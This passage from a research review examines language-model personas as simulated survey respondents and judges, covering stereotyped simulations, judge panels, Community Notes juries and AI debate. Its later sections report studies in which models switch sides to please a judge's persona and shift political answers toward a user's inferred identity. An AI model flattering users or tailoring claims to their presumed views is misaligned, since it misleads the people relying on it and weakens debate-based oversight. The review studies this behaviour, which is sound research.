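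Claude Opus 5.5 makes a milder version of this mistake. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* reports an average correlation between attitudes and political ideology of 0.26 for the real participants and 0.57 for simulations given only demographic traits. If two camps are the same size and a question splits the population evenly, the correlation equals the difference in support between the camps, so 0.26 would mean 63% against 37% and 0.57 would mean about 79% against 21%. Carro and colleagues' results show the same tendency on factual claims, where the gaps between groups were much larger for models with assigned beliefs than for people with those beliefs.

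The exaggeration was nearly symmetrical. On the 92 questions most closely tied to ideology, the demographic simulations leaned left by only 0.03 standard deviations. So a model can have little overall political bias and still make conservatives too conservative and liberals too liberal.

### Where the errors come from

Simulations predict individuals poorly because a typical prompt lists few traits. Crowd workers in Dong and colleagues' study were no more accurate than GPT-4 when given the same profiles, and more information raises accuracy considerably. But sparse profiles cannot explain flattening. A model that had learned that 70% of a party supports a policy could answer yes 70% of the time when given only a person's party. Simulations instead answer yes nearly every time, so flattening must have another cause.

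Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. They argue that this favors likely answers over varied ones. The mathematics does not quite support them. If 70% of texts continue with "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, at about 0.61, and rises to about 0.93 at q = 0.95. A model that learned this objective perfectly would reproduce the 70–30 split, so the objective alone should not flatten anything.

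The later stage of training is a more likely cause. Companies tune models on human ratings to make their answers helpful and acceptable, which tends to concentrate the answers on one view. Santurkar and colleagues compared models before and after this tuning. OpenAI's davinci, which had only learned to continue text, had an alignment of 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal Americans. The tuned text-davinci-003 had an alignment of 0.66 with very conservative Americans and 0.71 with very liberal ones, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. AI21's tuned model hardly differed from its untuned one, so the effect depends on how a company does the tuning.

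The lack of spread also differs among newer models. Claude Opus 5.5's demographic simulations varied too little, whereas the older GPT-4o showed little of this problem when simulating the same people. Better general ability does not automatically make personas more varied.

The outsiders' view probably has more to do with the training text. Wang and colleagues point out that online writing rarely states its author's identity, and when a text mentions that someone is blind or nonbinary, the writer is often somebody else. A prompt that names the identity therefore leads the model to draw more on writing about the group than on writing by it. They tested this by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since authors' names do appear next to what they write. The answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants without fully matching them, but names brought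 no such improvement for White personas.

### What richer personas can fix

To give the prompts more information, the researchers behind the Claude Opus 5.5 simulations had an AI interviewer talk to each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life story and views on current issues. Participants also completed surveys and took part in experiments. The researchers kept the target questions out of the prompts and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often a simulation gave the same answer as its participant on the General Social Survey.

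| Information about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and the person's own consistency. Most of the gain came from a small part of the interview. A bullet-point summary worked almost as well as the full transcript (68.7%), so the model relied on what people said more than how they said it. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, which the model could simply retrieve. They gave a basis for inferring the answers to another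 four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

The simulated groups also became more realistic, though all the errors below remained.

| Measure | People | Demographic traits | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
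| Variation along a single dimension | 14% | 43% | 24% |
| Average correlation with ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The rows on correlation and variation show that simulated people are more predictable than real people. A demographic persona's answers can largely be predicted from one another, while one answer from a real person is little help in predicting the rest.

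Richer information did not improve predictions of how participants played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' error was 0.27 with demographic traits and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Nobody knows whether a verdict after a debate is more like a survey answer or a choice in a game, so the success of interviews on surveys may not carry over to judging.

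Interviewing people for two hours is expensive, so it would help if one well-chosen fact about a person could partly replace the interview. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 contested statements from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). Statistical analysis sorted the statements into nine groups within which people's opinions were correlated, such as the supernatural and partisan politics. For each group, the researchers gave the model a person's opinion on one statement and had it predict their opinions on the others.

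ChatGPT's predictions were off by 1.70 points on average when the prompt gave only demographic traits, no better than with no information (1.68). Adding one of the person's opinions from the same group of beliefs reduced the error to 1.34, while adding one from a different group barely changed it (1.67). Even when the prompt included the person's answer to the question being predicted, the error was 0.42, because the model did not always repeat that answer.

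The gains varied widely by topic. For supernatural beliefs, the error halved from 2.58 to 1.26, so knowing that someone believes in talking to the dead helps a lot in predicting her views on astrology. On partisan topics, the error fell only from 1.41 to 1.34, and with GPT-4o mini from 1.19 to 1.15. There was less error to remove in politics, but knowing a person's view on gun control also did little to help the model predict her views on unions and the climate. This limits the use of belief personas in political debates, since the prompt may need to include an opinion close to the claim in question.

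Another remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. The interview researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the target questions. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, this raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. It also closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic simulations and people on eight measures of distortion, compared with 53.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning. The same training with only demographic traits reached 62.2% accuracy and closed 28% of the gap. Fine-tuning helps a model use good information about people but does not make up for a lack of it, and it requires human answers to the questions the model is supposed to predict. When researchers have those answers, a conventional statistical program can also predict them fairly well. Decision trees that used demographic traits and other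 survey answers reached 72.6% accuracy, about the same as Claude with interviews and survey answers.

Simpler adjustments are less effective. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, the model produced gibberish, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

### Harms in disputes over contested claims

A stereotyped judge attributes opinions to people who do not hold them. If a health agency tests a vaccine message on simulated rural conservatives who all reject it, the agency may conclude that it cannot persuade the group and stop trying. In the example above, that would mean giving up on the 30% who disagree with their party, who are often the people a message is most likely to persuade. Stereotyped judges also give each political side false evidence that the other is more uniform and more extreme than it is.

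Keeping only the verdicts about which a model is confident, as Dong and colleagues suggest, should improve accuracy, but it can make a simulation even less informative about dissenters. A model is likely to be confident when a person's traits all point to the same answer, and the people it then gets wrong are those whose views differ from what their traits suggest.

Simulated groups can also show effects that real people do not. In one of the five experiments that the interview researchers repeated, the human effect was close to zero (0.04 standard deviations, not significant). Simulations with demographic traits showed a significant positive effect of 0.23, while simulations with survey answers showed a significant negative one of −0.16. Only simulations with interviews matched the human finding of no significant effect. Without human data, a researcher could not have known which result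 to believe.

Wang and colleagues see this as a familiar injustice to marginalized groups. Outsiders have long spoken for disabled people, sometimes asking for things disabled people did not want. For example, caretakers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people prefer accommodation and less stigma. A simulation that resembles the outsiders' view repeats this error and makes it easier to commit. Prompting by identity also treats a person's race or gender as the source of their opinions, which can make differences between groups seem fixed. Wang and colleagues cite a warning that once people's choices are easy to predict, letting them choose for themselves will come to seem burdensome.

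### The case for coarse simulations

Someone piloting a study may not need simulations that accurately represent individuals. Wang and colleagues accept that simulations may supplement human participants in pilot studies, or replace them when taking part would expose people to distressing material. They consider labelling a relatively harmless use, because identity matters less there and human labels for a large dataset may cost too much.

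There is also some evidence that coarse simulations rank effects by size correctly. Across the five repeated experiments, the sizes of the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92 for simulations given both interviews and survey answers, and at 0.91 to 0.94 for those given interviews, survey answers or a self-written description. With only five data points, though, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99 by the usual approximation.

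Simulated effects may be in the right order, but with the best prompts they were typically 4.9 times too large. If the real effect of a message is 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A researcher who relied on a simulated effect of 0.98 would recruit only 17 per group and would very likely miss the real effect.

A coarse simulation is safer for finding faults in the materials, such as an ambiguous claim or a question that every persona answers identically. Mistakes there do little harm because people will judge the final version. Researchers who only want a wide range of reactions do not need demographic personas. For three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, random personas with details such as a pet's name or a favorite meal produced the most varied responses.

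## Panels of simulated judges with different views

Personas that match no real person can still be useful if they make judges less likely to share the same mistake, because a majority vote corrects a mistake only when most judges avoid it. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that diverse juries could also reduce judge hacking.

### When a vote corrects errors

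Suppose three judges each decide ten claims and each is right on seven. The accuracy of their majority vote depends on where their errors fall:

| | A is wrong on | B is wrong on | C is wrong on | Majority is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Copies of one model | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Errors shared in pairs | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 of 10 |

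If three judges are each right on 70% of claims and their errors are unrelated, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of claims and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. Three copies of one model that give identical verdicts stay at 70%. Running the copies at a higher temperature makes their verdicts vary, which can cancel random errors but not a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

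A persona helps a panel if it changes which claims the model gets wrong without adding many errors. Personas can easily add too many. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time with no assigned belief and 13% of the time with a false one. If a panel had one default judge and two judges given false beliefs, and their errors were otherwise unrelated, the majority would be right only about 21% of the time.

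### How many independent votes a panel contains

The formula given earlier for repeated verdicts by one persona also applies to panels. If the errors of n judges correlate at ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when they voted unanimously. A statistical test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of resampled panels, compared with 52% for a test that counted each item once.

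It is less clear what makes judges differ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data, combined 21 judge configurations and found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three judges from one family are worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. The paper concludes that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, judges still shared errors when the model family, prompt style or training seed changed. Neither paper tested personas with strong beliefs, which might change a model's errors more than rewording an instruction does.

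People's errors are much less alike. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, gave 18 language models a task that people had already done, which was to judge whether news headlines were real. Half of the headlines were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the social groups, for example by turning "men more likely than women" into "women more likely than men". They measured similarity with Yule's Q:

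Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Q measures how strongly two judges' errors are related. If two judges are each right on 70 of 100 headlines and their errors are unrelated, they would both be wrong on 9, and Q would be 0. If they are both wrong on 20, they are both right on 60 and each is right alone on 10, so Q is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / (60 × 20 + 10 × 10), or about 0.85. The average Q was 0.855 for pairs of models and 0.387 for pairs of people.

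### People voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate alone, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and calculated what each group would have decided. Half of the groups had a majority of grounded judges and half had a majority of erroneous ones. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 outvotes two people with confidences of 40 and 45, by 90 to 85. Under weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for any human protocol in the study. The gains under weighted and unweighted voting are both significant (p = .028), but weighting produced only two more correct groups out of 72 before the debate and two more after it.

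The debate and the vote both contributed to the gain. Among the 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from about 49% to 59%. A majority vote of three independent people who are each right 59% of the time would be right about 63% of the time, close to the groups' 62.5%. Voting did not help before the debate because most people in the erroneous groups were wrong.

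When the groups voted by simple majority after the debate, those with a grounded majority were right 83.3% of the time, and those with an erroneous majority were right 41.7% of the time. This 42-point gap is larger than the 26-point gap between grounded and erroneous individuals.

Unlike voting, discussion did not improve accuracy. In another condition, 127 people read a debate alone and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in online chat rooms of two to four people, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

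### Votes among language models

For the model panels, Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or a false belief in its prompt. The judges' beliefs were always split two to one or four to three. Each debate went to two panels that differed in only one judge's belief, so that the majority held the true belief in one panel and the false belief in the other. In uniform panels, every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, the researchers assigned each judge one of five commercial models at random and added a random demographic profile to its prompt.

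The figures below are percentages of correct answers. For voting and forced consensus, they refer to the panel's decision, and for free discussion to the judges' individual verdicts.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform judges, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | n/a |
| 7 uniform judges, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | n/a |
| 3 uniform judges, weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | n/a |
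| 7 uniform judges, weighted vote | 63.1 | 62.1 | n/a |
| 3 uniform judges, forced consensus | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 uniform judges, free discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 7 uniform judges, free discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| 3 diverse judges, free discussion | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| 7 diverse judges, free discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

No protocol significantly improved accuracy over the whole procedure, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate at the end than panels of three. Carro and colleagues conclude that the extra judges are hard to justify given their cost.

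However, the design makes a large gain from voting almost impossible, because the assigned beliefs keep average accuracy near 50% for panels, as they do for single judges. After the debate, simple majority votes were right 95.5% of the time in three-judge panels with a grounded majority and 12.1% of the time in those with an erroneous majority. Judges who held the false belief were wrong together, so their errors were strongly correlated. A panel whose members err on different claims might still gain from voting, but Carro and colleagues did not test voting with diverse panels.

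Confidence weighting worked better for people partly because their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. The models' confidence mostly reflected the prompt. Agreeing with the assigned belief added 10 points to a model's confidence, while being correct added only 3.5. Among grounded judges, a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time. Among erroneous judges the figure was 10% to 37%, so their rare correct answers usually got less weight than their mistakes.

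Weighted voting gave seven-judge panels a higher starting point than three-judge panels (63.1% against 52.5%). Carro and colleagues suggest that a confident minority of three can outweigh a majority of four more often than one judge can outweigh two. The debate did not increase this advantage.

### Discussion and conformity

In the discussions, the models judged the debate individually, shared their key points in one round, responded to one another in the next, and gave a final verdict. The debate moved judges towards their assigned beliefs, and the discussion then moved them away from those beliefs. In uniform three-judge panels that did not have to reach consensus, the accuracy of grounded judges rose from 91.2% to 97.1% after the debate and fell to 84.7% after the discussion. The accuracy of erroneous judges fell from 10.9% to 3.9% and then rose to 15.3%.

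Carro and colleagues attribute the reversal to conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority's view. In these panels, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Forced consensus was the only condition in which discussion significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Most of the drop came from panels with a grounded majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The scoring may explain part of this result, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. If most of those panels had a correct majority before the discussion, they would account for most of the 5-point drop.

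In uniform panels, judges in the minority held out less often when they were right than when they were wrong. If correct arguments are easier to defend, the reverse should have happened. The table shows how often minority judges changed their answer.

| Panel | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 uniform judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
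| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, grounded minority judges gave way more often than erroneous ones, even though they were more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may be more persuasive in a discussion among equals, or that the models may commit more firmly to a false belief in the prompt than to a true one. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is only weak evidence against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The pattern reversed in diverse panels of seven, and the evidence for that reversal is much stronger (p < .001 for the difference between uniform and diverse panels).

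The reversal fits the one clear benefit of discussion, which raised accuracy in diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). The debate had lowered these panels' accuracy, so after discussion they were only 3 points more accurate than before the debate. The gain in diverse three-judge panels was smaller and not significant after correction.

This benefit could come from the personas, the mix of models, or the combination, because the diverse panels varied the model and the demographic profile together. Diverse panels were also about 10 points more accurate than uniform ones before the debate, and their judges held the assigned false beliefs least firmly, which may have made them easier to correct. Separating these explanations would require at least two more kinds of panel, one with a single model and varied personas and one with varied models and no personas. Ideally, judges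 in both would hold the assigned beliefs equally firmly.

Abels and Lenaerts cite a 2024 experiment by Chuang and colleagues (separate from *Beyond Demographics*) in which models playing partisans showed human-like partisan bias but became more accurate after deliberating. Research on panels of models in general is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one paper in which voting improved performance on reasoning tasks by 13.2% and another in which the best single model easily beat every deliberation protocol.

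### Jurors modeled on real ratings

Instead of describing a juror in a prompt, researchers can train a model on a real person's past decisions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to online comments, where people often disagree about what counts as toxic. A standard classifier learns the majority's label and discards the minority's. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment, much as a recommender system predicts how a viewer will rate a film.

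The person deploying the system chooses the jury's composition, for example six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition. It can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a decision. Because the system models individuals, jurors from the same group can disagree, which counters the tendency of demographic personas to flatten differences within a group.

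Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many nonbinary members as the dataset's implicit jury, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' labels were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same label for everyone. The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new decisions are better, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with.

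Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, provides far more data of this kind. Users write notes on misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays those that people with differing views find helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts a rating:

predicted rating = μ + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

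Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and friendliness is a rater's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm estimates these values from the ratings and labels a note helpful if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters have a friendliness of 0, and their viewpoints are −0.5 on the left and +0.5 on the right. A partisan note has a helpfulness of 0.25 and a viewpoint of 0.6, so raters on the right give it 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.75 and raters on the left give it 0.15. A neutral note has a helpfulness of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0, so everyone gives it 0.65. If nine raters in ten are on the right, the partisan note has the higher average rating (0.69), but only the neutral note's helpfulness passes the threshold.

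De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, used these ratings to simulate a jury. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note had won enough support to appear. Their system has GPT-4o mini write 100 candidate notes for a post by combining existing ones, and the jury picks the best. Each juror has a viewpoint score and a friendliness score, both estimated from a real rater's history. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings predicts how that rater would respond to a candidate.

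The network predicts probabilities for "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and the system samples each juror's rating from those probabilities. When De and colleagues used the most likely rating instead, the jury gave too many "helpful" ratings. Personas that always take their party's majority position make a similar error.

On 70% of posts that the network had not seen in training, the jury's top choice was the note that real raters had scored highest, almost twice the rate of random guessing. With more than three notes to choose from, the jury matched the raters' top choice 49% of the time. De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, evenly split between left and right, to compare the system's notes with the best existing ones, and they preferred the system's 75.2% of the time. This figure combines the effects of the jury and of GPT-4o mini's writing. In a follow-up, 20 people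 preferred the jury's choice to a random candidate by the same model 61.5% of the time, which is a fairer estimate of what the simulated jury adds. The main experiment also used only posts for which the jury had already rated the new note above the existing ones.

More recent projects have been cautious about replacing human raters with models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes letting models write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test on X in which real users rated notes written by models. A larger share of human notes than of model notes reached "helpful" status, but the algorithm also rated a larger share of them unhelpful (4.1%, against 1.1% of model notes). The models' notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalizes, so these rates are not a fair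 comparison of quality.

Direct tests of a model as a rater support this caution. *GitSearch* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's helpfulness ratings of 300 notes with people's ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.45. It treated the model as good enough for diagnosing problems but relied on people for its main conclusions.

Simulated raters can also test the voting system itself. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes 10,750 artificial raters and 20,000 artificial notes, adjusted until the shares of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings matched the real ones. These raters follow a probability formula and don't read the notes, so they can show how an algorithm handles biased voters but can't predict anyone's opinion of a particular note.

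### Mixed crowds of people and models

On the headline task, the average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%, but the models' errors were much more alike than the people's. Abels and Lenaerts compared groups of eight people, groups of eight models and mixed groups, using three ways of combining the answers. A simple average counts every member equally, fixed weights favor members who do well overall, and local weights favor members who do well on a particular category of headline (age, gender or ethnicity).

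| Group of eight | Simple average | Fixed weights | Local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Strong models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

The strong models had the highest scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Adding people to random models did not help with a simple average and helped only slightly with fixed weights. Local weights benefited most from people's variety, probably because different people were reliable on different topics. Abels and Lenaerts learned the weights from headlines with known answers and tested them on others, so the method suits disputes that have a comparable set of settled cases.

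Mixing people with models also reduced prejudice that the models shared. Nearly all the models rated genuine headlines about good outcomes as more believable when they concerned White people than when they concerned African Americans. Averaging the models preserved this bias, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The locally weighted mixture of people and strong models reduced it to 0.04. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the models were significantly biased, but the models' average was. The experiment used a single dataset, and Abels and Lenaerts leave personas for future work as a possible way to add variety.

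Mixing people and models in a discussion brought smaller gains. Carro and colleagues placed 105 people in chat rooms, each with two models that argued opposite sides under different demographic personas, and did not tell the people what they were talking to. The people's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither gain was significant. The models' accuracy rose after the debate, but they lost most of that gain in the discussion. Grounded models went from 83.7% to 98.8%, then to 88.4%, and erroneous ones from 22.1% to 32.6%, then to 24.4%. The two models in a room gave the same answer 34% of the time after the debate, and the discussion did not change that.

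## Debaters who know the judge's persona

A persona in a judge's prompt affects how the judge weighs arguments. If the debaters know the persona, it can also affect which arguments they make. A debater facing a judge who distrusts vaccines might argue the anti-vaccine side if it can choose, or otherwise select evidence to suit that judge.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested which side debaters argue when they can choose, using questions with no agreed answer. The group ran this study before its debates about technologies.

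### Choosing a side to suit the judge

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 300 questions, of which 250 were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The other 50 were contentious matters of opinion.
2. They put each question five times to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and counted the most frequent answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.
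3. They wrote judge personas by hand to oppose those beliefs. For a model that put doing one's duty above retribution, the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice.
4. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which of two positions it wanted to defend. They also asked without describing the judge.

Models often abandoned their earlier answer when the judge's persona opposed it, but rarely did so when the prompt did not describe the judge. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < .0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

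Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever one is talking to. But the prompt made winning the goal, and a lawyer who could choose would also prefer the side the judge already favors, so the models may have been following instructions. An agreeable judge or one with irrelevant traits would have been a useful control, since any description of a judge might change a model's choice. They also concede that their measure of belief is fairly weak, because a model can repeat an answer consistently without being committed to it.

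Even if the models were only following instructions, their choices are a problem for the original debate proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers. Two debaters who want to please a skeptical judge may both give the skeptical answer, leaving nobody to argue against it. Carro and colleagues avoided this by automatically assigning the second debater the opposite position. When experimenters assign both sides, the judge's persona can only change how a debater argues.

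### Speaking order, persuasiveness and argument quality

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates without a persona. The researchers told it to be objective, although they had told the debaters to expect a judge with particular views. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to suit a judge, but not that doing so helps them win.

The four models debated each question in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's argument for the current round before writing its own. In sequential debates, the second debater could answer the first within the round and had the last word. Each pair held 290 sequential debates. With a fair judge, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and between 128 and 162 in 95% of cases. The second debater won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings. The small open models in the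 group's later study favored the first argument instead, so speaking order needs to be checked for each judge and format.

To compare persuasiveness, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. The rating formula predicts that o3 would beat Gemini 76% of the time, and it won 80%. All four models had higher ratings in debates where they argued for their own belief than in debates where they argued against it. Models also won more consultancies when they argued for what they believed.

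Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could explain it equally well. On repeated trials of the same question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 85.9% in sequential debates and 84.5% in simultaneous ones, whichever models were arguing. Suppose a judge ignores the arguments, always picks its own answer, and shares a debater's belief on 80% of questions. That debater will win 80% of the time when it argues for its belief and 20% when it argues against it, even if its arguments are equally good. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's beliefs probably mattered a great deal, but they did not measure those beliefs.

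Their test of argument quality suggests the same. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief on a question, and rated those against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < .0001 for each). If these arguments were better and still lost more often, the judge's decisions may have depended more on which side was arguing than on how well it argued. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they doubt that this applies to models.

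### Assistants that adjust to the user

The debaters had instructions to win. Two 2026 studies show that models also adjust their political positions when nobody asks them to persuade anyone.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items built from 450 American policy dilemmas. The prompt included the user's political type (such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives"), the user's opinion on the news item, both, or neither. Three models, including two of the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

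All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's political type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. For three of the models, the table shows the difference between their shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's view.

| Model | Political type only | Stated opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
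| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Models that responded strongly to the political type tended to respond weakly to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). The choice of persona therefore matters, because a political persona gives a debater the judge's political type and a belief persona gives it an opinion. Kimi-K2.5 would probably tailor its arguments more to political personas, and Llama to belief personas. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 still moved 6.9 points to the right. As a debater, it would argue to the stereotype even if the judge's prompt explicitly contradicted it.

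Giving the model its own political persona changed its starting position but hardly affected how far users could move it. The persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts. A debater told to be a firm liberal may therefore still shift towards a conservative judge's views. The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because GPT-4.1 wrote the materials and the scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on 100 responses).

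*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested longer conversations. Scripted users revealed their views over seven turns, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The users ranged in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and they held 7,500 such conversations with six systems. The abortion scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). On the climate scale, 10 is the scientific consensus.

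| System | Abortion answers refused | Shift towards the user per step (abortion) | Climate answer to strong skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 9.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 9.97 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 9.97 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 9.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | n/a | 9.47 |

GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. Most other systems gave few answers (65 for Claude), so their shifts are based on little data. Claude also refused less often with strong conservatives, taking a position in 35% of its responses to them and only about 3% of its responses to everyone else.

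On climate change, four systems gave skeptics and believers almost identical answers. Grok's answers shifted towards the skeptics' view, and Gemma declined to take a position in about half of its answers to skeptics. This suggests that debaters would choose the judge's side less often on factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, than on the moral questions Carro and colleagues used. However, Timoneda's systems answered users in their own voice, and a debater told to win may behave differently.

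Timoneda also asked each system to guess the user's position from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), and the guesses rose with every step of the scripted identity. Judges who ask questions during the debate, as Rahman and colleagues' judges do, may therefore reveal their persona to debaters who weren't told it.

### Tailored arguments and real people

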